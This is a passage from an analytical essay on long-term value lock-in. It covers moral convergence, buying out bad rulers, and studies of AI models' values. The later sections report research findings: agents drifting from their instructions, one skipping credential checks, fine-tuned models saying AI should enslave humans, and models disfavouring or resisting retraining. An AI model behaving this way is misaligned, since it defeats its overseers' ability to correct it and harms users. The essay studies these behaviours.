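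Wealth would do little to help anyone who still disliked the result. Space settlers who spent money on schools, art and repairing old wrongs would build wealth more slowly than rivals who reinvested everything. Like the ordinary families with $40 billion each, they could keep getting richer while their share of all wealth shrank to almost nothing.

The wealth might not last. Assadi points out that if there is a limit to what people can produce from a fixed stock of resources, population growth could eventually push incomes back to subsistence. If total output stopped rising once citizens were 8,100 times as rich as today, as in the takeover example, thirteen doublings of the population would bring income per person back to about today's level. Human populations would take centuries to double thirteen times, but digital people who copied themselves once a year would take thirteen years. The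 case for leaving costs to richer descendants would then apply only to the generations who lived before population growth brought incomes back down.

Assadi considers three things that could prevent an evolutionary future, one that results from competition and that nobody chose: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a defensive advantage so large that communities could ignore their rivals. If competition is certain to win without any of them, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the probability that all three are missing. If each has a 50% chance of occurring, given that the ones before it on the list have failed, that probability is at least 12.5%. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular figure, and leaves open how good or bad such a future would be.

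All three would also help a deliberate settlement last, so competition is an unreliable means of repair. If competition continues, it may settle into an outcome nobody wanted, and if something stops it, whoever is in charge at the time has one less reason to change.

### Whether reflection would correct mistakes

A more hopeful argument is that people with enough time and knowledge would find and fix their mistakes. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) says it is generally reasonable to assume that future people could solve a problem if we could solve it now. He makes exceptions for cases where their values have changed so much that they no longer see a problem, or where a bad standard has become too expensive to replace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had read the argument in advance, suggested by email that many sufficiently good civilisations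 might "over time asymptote to the optimal track", which would make such exceptions less worrying.

*Beyond Existential Risk* takes this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of what is possible would go on to achieve 90%, much as gravity pulls in an object that passes close enough to a planet. If values work like this, the exact starting point hardly matters, and a society with decent habits of thought but a bad constitution would eventually write a better one.

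Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, discusses several reasons to take the idea seriously. Much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and AI could help them find out who is right. AI might also reason about ethics better than any human and let each person explore where millions of years of reflection would lead. People who care about the distant future tend to save more, so their share of wealth may grow. And over the past few centuries, opinion in much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy.

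Wealth could help too, by making it cheaper to act on moral beliefs. Suppose a ruler's satisfaction is

*U* = 100 ln(*x*) + *y*

where *x* is what he spends on himself each year and *y* is what he spends on doing good, both in millions of dollars. An extra million for himself adds about 100/*x*, while an extra million for doing good always adds 1, so he stops raising his own spending once it reaches $100 million. If he has $100 million a year, he gives nothing away. If he has $200 million he gives half, and if he has $100 billion he gives 99.9%. The falling value of an extra dollar, which drives growth discounting, would in this case also pay for repair.

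But the same equation also applies if *y* is spending on temples to the wrong god or statues of the ruler. Some people may also want to keep acquiring galaxies, as a collector would. Billionaires' current giving isn't very encouraging either. MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that.

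Many readers of MacAskill and Moorhouse's drafts thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and then pursuing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree. If believing that something is good automatically makes a person want to do it, a dictator who likes his present aims has a reason to forbid his AI advisers from discussing ethics. If moral beliefs don't automatically motivate people, he can listen to his advisers' moral arguments, agree with them and carry on as before. People already respond to charity appeals in both ways, either avoiding them or agreeing with them and not giving.

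Reflection may also have no single endpoint. If moral truth doesn't exist independently of what people want, those who start with different values may reach different conclusions without making any mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but could be far apart after a hundred miles. Nearly everyone today values health and wealth, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, so this agreement is weak evidence of what people would choose once they had as much of both as they wanted.

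Past moral progress has other explanations besides reflection. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many other reforms happened because the people who suffered could protest or go on strike. Chickens can't do either, and neither could digital workers designed to enjoy servitude, so a rich society that exploited them might never hear a complaint.

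MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After considering moral convergence and possible bargains between people with different values, he now puts it at 5% to 10%. Convergence seems most likely to help a society whose members can still argue freely and act on what they decide. After a takeover, it would depend on the curiosity and conscience of a few rulers, who would probably not be the most reflective people. Bostrom's remark was about civilisations that are already good enough. In the same email, he counted getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state as an existential catastrophe.

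### Evidence that would favour this view

The fall of another ordinary dictatorship would be weak evidence for this view, because people on both sides expect regimes without AGI to fall. It would be stronger evidence if governments that had replaced most of their soldiers and police with machines fell as often as other governments. It would also be stronger evidence if the goals of AI systems kept drifting even though developers regularly compared the systems with stored originals, or if a long series of leaders in AI each lost their advantage before they could use it to gain power.

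Evidence for moral convergence would have to come from people who gain nothing by agreeing. Several groups with very different values could reflect separately for some years, with AI advisers from different developers. If they reached the same conclusions about animals or digital minds, which can't argue for themselves, that would be a surprising and encouraging result. It would be more encouraging if the groups then gave up something valuable because of their conclusions.

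## The view that later wealth can buy repair

People can undo a bad settlement without agreeing about what is good, if those who dislike it pay the others to give it up. Descendants thousands of times richer than us could offer enormous sums, and this may be the best reason to leave the problem to them. Since the 1980s, economists have argued about a smaller version of this question, whether people can get stuck with bad keyboards and video recorders when better ones exist.

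### When people replace a bad standard

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists were stuck with the QWERTY keyboard. He thought a rival layout by August Dvorak was far better, but nobody learned it because few machines had it, and vice versa. The economist Brian Arthur described the general problem with a table of payoffs. The first person to choose between two technologies gets 10 from A and 4 from B, so she chooses A. Both get more useful as more people adopt them, which gives the next person more reason to choose A. But B gains more from each new user, and a group of more than thirty people would all be better off if they used B.

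The economists Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that this is a real failure only if people could fix it for less than they would gain. If switching would cost more, they are right not to switch, even if they wish they had started with something else. If it would cost less, someone can usually make money by organising the switch. David had repeated a claim that typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard would recover the cost within ten days. If that were true, an employer with 1,000 typists could have retrained them all and made a net gain within a month, without waiting for anyone else to change. In Arthur's example, a company that owned B could pay the first thirty users to take it and earn the money back from later ones.

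Video recorders are a better documented case. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, and buyers had a reason to choose the format their friends already used. But the first VHS machines sold there could record for four hours, against two for Betamax, and within months they were outselling it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the two formats were nearly equal in other respects, and that buyers got the longer tapes they wanted despite Sony's head start. Others often cite the case as an example of an inferior format winning by luck.

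Growth could make some repairs much easier to pay for. In the earlier takeover example, the vote on local planning is worth $4 a year to a citizen today and about $2.9 million a year after thirty years. Suppose that restoring it would cost $10,000 per citizen, once, and that machines do the work, so the price doesn't rise with incomes. The vote would take 2,500 years to be worth its cost at today's value, but little more than a day at its value thirty years later.

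This is a serious challenge to the case for acting early. If people replace bad arrangements whenever the gain exceeds the cost, and growth keeps raising the gain, then most bad arrangements should eventually be replaced. But Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their conclusion to private markets and added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Sony couldn't use force to stop people from using VHS machines, but a government can use force to stop people from replacing it. A company can also sell a better keyboard to one office at a time, whereas a country can't try out a new constitution in one place while the old government runs the rest.

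### What very rich people would want

For money to repair a settlement of values or power, somebody has to want to spend it that way. The main reason to expect this is that people run out of selfish uses for money. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* writes the idea as

*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*)

where *x* is what a person spends on herself, *y* is what she spends on her ideals, *f* flattens as *x* rises and *g* is close to a straight line. Economists call such preferences quasilinear.

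The ruler in an earlier example had preferences like these, and gave away nearly everything once he was rich enough. The argument also works for people whose ideals are so weak that nobody would notice them today. Take a citizen with $40,000 a year and let

*U* = 10 ln(*x*) + *y*

with both amounts in millions of dollars. An extra dollar spent on herself is worth 10/*x* times as much to her as a dollar spent on her ideals. At her present income that is 250 times as much, so she gives nothing away. Thirty years later she has $324 million a year. She stops raising her own spending at $10 million, where the two uses are equally valuable, and spends the other $314 million, or 97%, on her ideals. If most people are like her, then how little they give now says almost nothing about what they would give later.

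Ideals could also give buyers something to offer rulers. A ruler who values power for its own sake might sell it fairly cheaply today. Once he was 8,100 times as rich, no luxury could tempt him, by the same arithmetic that made it impossible to compensate very rich citizens for losing self-government. But if he also cares about something without limit, such as building temples or protecting forests, buyers can offer him more of that.

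As with the ruler, the money could go to the wrong ideals, and a slight preference can decide where all of it goes. Suppose the citizen thinks $1 million spent on temples is worth 1 and $1 million spent on undoing an old injustice is worth 0.9. If each additional million is worth as much to her as the last, she spends all $314 million on temples and nothing on the injustice, even though she cares about it almost as much.

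Some selfish wants may be limitless too. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who would find 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or who would like 2,000 blissful copies of themselves. Others may just want more than their rivals have. A person who only wants to be the richest in the world can stop once she is, but everyone she has overtaken then has a reason to continue, so together such people could use up any amount of wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, about one in 100 people with limitless wants will be altruists.

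### Trading with people who disagree

A minority that small might still get much of what it wants by trading. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian who gives little to charity, and Paul gives 10% of his income to the poor but eats meat. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Each thinks the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind. Ord also includes cases where only one side has a moral motive, as when Victoria pays someone to stop eating meat.

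Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to space. Suppose most people want a comfortable, free and varied society on a scale they can imagine, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much well-being as possible, wherever it is. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians could take every other galaxy within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. If they instead split every galaxy in half, the majority would lose half of the only galaxy it cared about and gain half of billions of others it had no use for.

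The first allocation of resources might not matter much, because later trade could correct it. If an early treaty gave the Milky Way to the utilitarians and the other galaxies to everyone else, the two sides would gladly swap. Trade could also fix wrongs that the majority doesn't recognise. Suppose most people don't care how companies treat digital workers, and decent treatment would cost 1% of world output. A minority that earned 5% of world income could pay for all of it with a fifth of its income.

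Little of this trade happens now. Ord imagines two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000 to opposing campaigns on gun control. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, and both would prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, but almost nothing exists to help strangers make such deals. Trust is part of the problem, because each donor has to believe that the other will keep the agreement and that the other really was going to give to the campaign. *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), a blog post about Ord's work, discusses the second kind of trust. It gets harder as more money becomes available, because if people pay well to prevent things they hate, others will start planning those things to get paid.

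Moorhouse and MacAskill think advanced AI would help with much of this, because each person could have a vast number of AI delegates looking for deals at almost no cost. People would still have reasons to trade, since they would differ about where they want resources, how soon they want them and how much risk they will accept. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the longer essay, MacAskill calls trade between people who only partly agree the most likely way to get close to the best possible future.

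### Bargains that fail

The swap of galaxies worked because each side gave up something it hardly wanted. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives a numerical example. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to remove the suffering in them, even if most habitats are lost. Each side has a 50% chance of winning complete control, which it values at 100, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. The ecologists care most about large animals and the variety of species, so a compromise in which the welfarists mainly remove insects and keep some of every species might guarantee each side 60.

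Suppose two religions want as many temples as possible, each to its own god. Half of all resources would be worth 50 to each, the same as an even chance of winning everything. A deal would spare them the resources lost in fighting, but neither would gain anything else from it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that either religion would find it easier to trade with an environmentalist, who wants something else. Tomasik also considers someone for whom value rises with the square of resources. Half the resources would be worth only 25 to her, so she would rather gamble on getting everything. He thinks such people are rare.

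Some people won't accept money for something they hold sacred. Tomasik cites research suggesting that offering to pay them makes them less willing to compromise, though they may give up one sacred thing for another. A government that refused a trillion dollars for a holy site might accept a formal apology and the return of a different site.

Waiting until people are richer can make a bargain harder to reach and repair more expensive. If the citizen with $40,000 a year isn't sure of ever getting a share of the growth, a firm promise of $10 million a year would be worth as much to her as $55 million a year spent on her ideals, and she might give up any claim to distant galaxies in return. Once everyone has $10 million a year, that promise is worth nothing, and anyone who wants her claim has to offer as much for her ideals as the claim would provide. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point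 about bargaining before and after people become very rich.

A majority might also forbid what a minority values most. In his summary, MacAskill compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which on one view of well-being ban some of the best experiences money can buy. A person can't get a banned good by offering more money for it, unless she can pay the majority to change the law.

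Threats are more worrying, because they exploit people's values to take their money. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he pays her. Bob loses whether or not he gives in. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that there is little public research on the problem, partly because writing about threats may encourage them. Even if people carried out only a few threats, the harm could be great. On a view that gives harm ten times the weight of the good the same resources could do, using 9% of all resources to carry out threats would cancel nearly all the good done with the other 91%.

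All these trades also require someone who has good values and enough power to bargain. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds values that would lead to a very good future. Among a million people with some power, about 1,000 would hold those values and could offer to trade. Among nine rulers picked at random, the chance that even one would hold them is less than 1%, and people who seize power aren't a random sample. Those outside the ruling group would have little to offer because, as Tomasik says, each side's share of a compromise depends on its chance of winning if the two fought. The concentration of wealth therefore matters even if everyone is rich.

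### Why rulers don't sell their power

The economist Ronald Coase is known for the idea that if people can bargain freely and enforce their agreements, they will end up with the most valuable arrangement no matter who holds the rights at the start. If a factory's smoke costs its neighbours more than a filter would, the neighbours can pay for the filter. Applied to politics, this suggests that citizens should be able to buy out a bad ruler whenever freedom would make the country better off.

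Daron Acemoglu explained in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) why people often can't pay a ruler to give up power. Suppose a country produces 100 a year and its ruler takes 30, leaving 70 for everyone else. Under an elected government, people could expect to keep what they earned, so they would invest more and output would be 150. If they paid the ruler 50 a year to resign, they would still have 100, so everyone would gain. But once he has resigned, the new government can keep the 50, so the deal fails for the same reason as the earlier offer of a trillion dollars for free elections.

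He could instead stay in office and promise to behave like an elected government, in exchange for the same 50. But people would have to build factories before knowing whether he would keep his word, and once the factories existed he could take 100 and nobody could stop him. People foresee this, so they don't build, and output stays at 100. Courts can't enforce his promise the way they enforce a business loan, because control of the courts is part of the power being sold.

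Acemoglu concludes that a country can keep institutions that make it poorer even when everyone understands the damage, because rulers care about what they get rather than the country's total wealth. Rulers who step down often keep control of some armed force. Augusto Pinochet gave up the presidency of Chile in 1990 but stayed head of the army, which helped protect him from prosecution. He gave up that command in March 1998, and British police arrested him in London seven months later.

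*The Political Coase Theorem*, which describes a laboratory experiment, supports the emphasis on promises. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to bind themselves, even when some players could bind themselves more than others and when using these options meant redistributing political power. In a laboratory, though, the experimenter enforces the rules, and a ruler and his subjects have no one in that role.

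### Whether AI could enforce the sale

A sufficiently trusted AI system might fill that role. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, and the treaty bots described earlier are one form these could take. To buy out the ruler in the example, the citizens would give an AI fifty years of payments, and the ruler would give it control of the army. The AI would then transfer the army to an elected government and the money to the ruler at the same moment. If either side failed to deliver, the AI would return everything.

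This would solve the problem of broken promises if people could check what the AI would do and nobody could alter it afterwards. People can't yet check this reliably. The handover would also be dangerous for a ruler who suspected that the AI's builders had made it secretly loyal to his opponents. But if engineers solved these problems, Acemoglu's argument would be much weaker.

Later wealth would do less for people who have nothing to sell. In the example, buying out the ruler paid for itself because free citizens worked and invested more, which raised output from 100 to 150. If machines do all the work, output may be the same under either government. His subjects would then need something he wants and can't take, such as assets in another country.

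The contract would be more useful within the ruling group. Suppose one of the nine rulers wants free elections and the others mostly want galaxies. He could offer them his share of space in return for their votes, and an AI could enforce the deal. But AI enforcement could also prevent such a deal. Each ruler might worry that the others would restore elections and leave him to face trial, so all nine might first sign an AI-enforced contract that forbade any of them ever to propose elections.

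### Britain buys out its slave owners

Britain's abolition of slavery shows that money can help end a wrong without fully repairing it. On 28 August 1833 Parliament passed an act to free more than 800,000 enslaved people in the British Empire. According to *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022), the compromise that helped secure the act included £20 million for slave owners for the loss of their "property", or about £25 for each person freed. The sum was around 40% of the Treasury's annual income and 5% of the country's output. The same share of Britain's output today would be roughly £150 billion.

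A University College London project has traced awards to 46,000 slave owners, according to REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. The people they had enslaved got nothing. The act also made most of them "apprentices", who had to keep working for their former owners without pay for up to six years, though Parliament ended the scheme early, in 1838. Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* adds that the act didn't cover some British territories, such as India.

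Parliament borrowed most of the money, and Tax Justice Network (2020) reports, citing the Treasury, that taxpayers finished repaying the debt only in 2015. Britain therefore left part of the cost of abolition to richer descendants, as growth discounting recommends. It could do this because lenders were willing to advance the money in 1835. But it could not have postponed abolition itself until 2015 in the same way, because later taxpayers could not have given back the whole lives that people would have spent enslaved in the meantime.

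The sale avoided the problem Acemoglu describes because Parliament had authority over both sides. Owners could expect Parliament to pay, since the Bank of England administered the awards and the government needed investors to keep trusting its debt. Once the law had changed, owners also could not take the money and keep holding people as property. Many of them mainly wanted an income, which money replaces well. The sale was a moral trade of the mixed kind Ord describes, in which one side gained something it thought right and the other gained cash.

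The act also allowed a few forced sales in the other direction. According to The National Archives, apprentices could buy their release from an estate against their employer's will. A right like this removes the seller's power to refuse, but it needs a government the seller has to obey. The act's version also did little for apprentices whose employers didn't pay them.

The United States tried something similar with less success. In 1862 Congress paid loyal owners in Washington $300 for each person it freed, according to Econlib. At that price, freeing all four million enslaved people in the country would have cost $1.2 billion. President Lincoln offered to pay the slave states still in the Union to abolish slavery, but none agreed that year. Congress could impose a sale in Washington because it governed the city directly. Further south, slave owners controlled their own governments and had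 raised an army, and ending slavery there took a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

The British case is weaker evidence for repair than it first seems. Parliament ended slavery by buying out the owners, but it didn't try to make up for what the enslaved people had already lost. Wealth made the purchase affordable, but it doesn't explain why anyone wanted to make it. The victims had almost no money, and the buyers were outsiders whom a long public campaign and enslaved people's own revolts had helped persuade that slavery was wrong.

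### What money could reverse

Later wealth should be able to replace a bad technical standard. It could probably also replace a bad law that survives because someone earns an income from it, by compensating those people, as long as a court or parliament can hold both sides to the deal. It could often correct a bad division of resources between people who want different things. It is reasonable to put off repairing losses like these, though for people who want the same things as the present owners, the price may rise as fast as their own wealth.

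Power is harder to buy back, and much depends on how complete the takeover is. A military government that needs foreign loans, or skilled workers who could emigrate, has a reason to negotiate and a foreign guarantor it might trust. A world government with a robot army has no such need and no outside guarantor. Its subjects could be billionaires and still depend on one of their rulers sharing their goals. Even then, a ruler who valued power for its own sake would be easier to buy out before the growth than after it.

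Wealth and AI-enforced contracts could help meet some of the four conditions for repair set out earlier, but neither makes anyone want to pay for repair. If everyone with money in Britain in 1833 had believed slavery was right, a Britain 8,100 times as rich could have afforded to enslave many more people.

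## What present AI systems show about fixed values

British opinion about slavery changed greatly within a few decades. People who think lock-in is feasible expect AI systems to hold their founders' values for far longer, and researchers have begun to test how well present systems hold any values. A model's values might drift during use, or developers might change them deliberately. Experiments have produced a fair amount of evidence about both, but much less about whether people will want to change a model's values when they can.

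### Whether models have consistent preferences

An AI system can keep its values only if it has some to begin with. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no consistent ranking. Random answers would produce a circle like this in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The rate fell sharply as models got bigger, to below 1% for the largest.

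A model's ranking can be consistent even if nobody intended it. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models' rankings were also more alike than those of smaller models, probably because developers train them on much of the same text. If so, an accidental bias in that text could affect many systems at once.

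A model answering a questionnaire doesn't have to act on its answers, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. The models tended to pick the shorter version of a job more often when it was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. All 20 avoided questions when the asker wouldn't like the honest answer. Again, more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

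Some of this consistency appears only after researchers adjust the answers statistically. The choices of several of the 20 models depended strongly on an option's place in the list, an effect that Wang and colleagues removed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports few circular choices, but finds that models are sensitive to an option's position and to the other options offered. If a model's choices depend partly on the order of the options, its values are stable only on average.

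A model can also rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a ranking to the choices of each of seven models, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of further choices. They then had the models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. AI judges that didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done after a plain appeal for effort won 77% of comparisons.

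This matters for lock-in because an AI guardian would have to work hard for its constitution, and preferring the constitution in a questionnaire is weak evidence that it would. The result fits the view in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models take their goals from users' prompts and have no drive to preserve themselves. But the models did worse work, without being told to, when winning would fund something harmful. Training had evidently given them some dispositions that affected their behavior, even if their rankings of outcomes didn't.

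### Drift over long tasks

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then sent it news and emails that favoured the other goal. The main drift score was the fall in the share of the budget that went to stocks suited to the assigned goal. A model told to minimise emissions would score 0.2 if it put 80% of its money into low-emission companies without this pressure and 60% with it.

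The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a simple instruction to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with a simple instruction to minimise emissions. A more forceful instruction reduced drift in every model. With that instruction, the best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which is about as much text as a novel.

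Newer models did much better in the same simulation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that essentially no model drifted over 30 rounds of trading except the oldest, GPT-4o mini. They then let GPT-4o mini drift and had the newer models take over its fund. Many continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently across the tests. In one version, several models worked out the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. A long-lived institution would regularly hand unfinished work from one system to the next, so testing each new system on a fresh task would miss part of the danger.

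The direction of drift can depend on what a model has learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models a series of twelve programming tasks. In one experiment, they instructed the model to save time by not rechecking users' credentials, but included code comments arguing for security. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in every run. It showed no such drift when the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed. There were exceptions, including a model that stopped anonymising personal data when comments urged it to do so. But much of the apparent drift in these tests may be models abandoning a recent instruction in favour of values they learned earlier and more deeply in training. If so, the trained values are more stable than the drift scores suggest, and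 written instructions alone may not preserve a founder's values.

These experiments changed only the text given to the models, not their weights. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes how AI agents with frozen weights can still become less reliable as they compress, confuse and revise their own notes. *ReLiveGym* (2026) runs agents through weeks of replayed events. One agent, which was supposed to deliver a daily digest, worked normally for a week, then was inactive for three weeks before trying to deliver the remaining digests. Keeping a model's conduct the same therefore requires controlling what it reads and remembers, as well as keeping an exact copy of it.

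Regular resets may help keep an AI system's values from drifting. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave AI agents short statements of values and had them improve a program over 15 sessions. One statement favoured bold change and another favoured caution. The researchers restored the original statement before every session, and the differences lasted. Across six kinds of task, a run with the bold values outscored a run with the cautious ones about 79% of the time. When the agents could revise their own values, the gaps narrowed, because the best performers got worse and the worst got better. This is a small example, and the study measured success at programming rather than moral conduct.

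Getting the intended values into a system may be harder than keeping them there. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), three models played 1,200 characters based on respondents to the World Values Survey, in about 4,000 conversations. More than half of the characters failed to express their assigned values from the start, and only 2% to 7% drifted later. Assigning values in a prompt is much cruder than training a model, but a founder who relied on prompting would be more likely to preserve the wrong values than to lose the right ones.

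### Changing values through training

Developers can change a model far more thoroughly by training it further, and sometimes they change more than they meant to. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples didn't mention ethics, yet the resulting model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. When the examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a class on security, the effect disappeared. The model had apparently learned something about the sort of character who would secretly write bad code.

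The damage was also easy to undo. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored a model that had gone wrong in this way. Deliberate changes can spread to new situations too. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to share the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens, with profiles drawn from US census data. The model's political bias fell, including in scenarios the training hadn't covered.

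Future models may be harder to change. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rank futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models ranked such futures lower, especially when the reversal involved a strong preference. This was another questionnaire, and the researchers say it doesn't show models actively resisting change. But in some other experiments, models have acted to preserve their existing values during retraining.

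For now, anyone who holds a model's weights and has enough skill can change its values. A mistake in those values therefore need not last, but it is also harder to rely on an AI system for a permanent guarantee, even of free elections, because a later government could retrain it.

### Models that learn from people who learned from models

Being able to retrain a model helps only if somebody wants to do it, and models may influence what people want. Suppose millions of people ask a chatbot about moral questions, adopt some of its opinions and repeat them online. Developers then train the next version on those posts. People take the new model's agreement as independent confirmation, though it partly learned those opinions from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could make a whole population confident of something false.

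Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person takes noisy measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, which draws on everybody's. The AI gives each person's estimate a weight of *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight of *λ*₂. Nobody allows for the fact that the AI's estimate already contains their own evidence, so they count that evidence again every time it comes round. Each trip round the loop multiplies its weight by

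*R* = (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂

If *R* is 0.9, each echo is fainter than the last, and each piece of evidence eventually counts about ten times. Old and new evidence end up counting about equally, so later measurements can correct early errors. If *R* is 1.1, the echoes grow. Evidence that has made fifty trips counts about 1,280 times, while evidence that has made ten counts about 19 times. People then become certain of whatever the first few measurements suggested. With 100 people, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1.

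The mathematics assumes that people never realise the AI is repeating them. It also concerns a question with a right answer, so applying it to values requires further argument. Qiu and colleagues mention forces that work against the loop, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion. People may also give each source less weight as the number of sources grows.

In a simulation of the loop in ordinary language, a small OpenAI model played 100 people with opinions taken from an internet debating forum. Another copy played an expert who read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. After 200 rounds, opinion on each of four topics had gathered near one extreme. This result is less surprising given that the simulated people kept consulting the expert and received no new evidence about the world.

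The third part of the study used 837,989 real conversations that a public website had recorded over about a year, from 167,062 people using OpenAI's models. Qiu and colleagues sorted the ideas in people's messages into a tree, with related ideas on neighbouring branches, and measured how widely the messages ranged over it. They focused on ideas about morality, politics and religion. Over the year, this diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward on all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity pointed to a decline after such switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

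These are early signs at most. Something else may have changed on the same dates, and the study can't show that each new version had learned from people who used the previous one. It also measured the range of topics people raised rather than their beliefs, and someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may have started asking a priest instead.

### Assistants tied to past preferences

Moral change could also slow down even if people still disagree. Suppose a woman's AI assistant has learned over ten years that she thinks children should defer to their parents. When she starts to have doubts, the assistant still chooses news, drafts letters and gives advice to suit her old opinion. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates a society of 1,000 people who all have assistants like this. Their values respond to friends, experience, chance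 and the assistant's picture of what they used to want.

For one person in steadily changing circumstances, the model gives a simple result. The distance between her values and those that would suit her circumstances settles at

(*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*)

where *v* is how fast circumstances change, *w* is how fast she learns from experience, *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her, and *λ* is how fast it updates that picture. At the paper's standard settings *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the distance. If *α* is 0.5, the distance is six times what it would be without an assistant.

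She still changes as fast as her circumstances do, but stays further behind them. The delay is easier to see after a sudden change. The paper's simplified equations imply that people with strongly influential assistants would eventually recover from a shock, although in one simulation they still appeared stuck with outdated values when the run ended 120 steps later. At the standard settings, the remaining gap would halve about every 14 steps without an assistant, every 32 with a pull of 0.1, and every 89 with a pull of 0.5.

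The delay can affect a whole society if its institutions follow public opinion. If institutions respond to opinion as quickly as people learn from experience, society in the model changes at half the pace that outside pressures alone would produce, even without assistants. With assistants, the pace falls to a third if the pull is 0.1, and to a seventh if it is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", though strictly it is a slowdown. They suggest that assistants should update faster and exert less pull when a user's circumstances are changing.

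These results are theoretical, and they assume that circumstances always determine which values are best. If a society were moving towards persecution, people whose assistants kept them as tolerant as before might be its best protection. The simulated population also has no deaths and no children with new opinions, so the results apply at most within a generation. AI can also change people's views rather than preserve them. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

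### A written constitution that expects revision

Developers' own values could make everyone's values more alike. In an extension of the model by Tomašev and colleagues, all assistants share a set of written principles, and local differences in values shrink even when people have little influence on one another. It therefore matters whether developers treat such principles as final.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The document mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, and sets firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases. As Tomašev and colleagues note, Anthropic acknowledges in it that rules are predictable but can fail in situations nobody foresaw, whereas judgement can adapt. Anthropic also accepts that training may have given a model mistaken values without anyone noticing, so it asks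 Claude, during the present period, not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when its other ethical commitments conflict with this. People could then still correct a model with bad values, as long as it followed this instruction.

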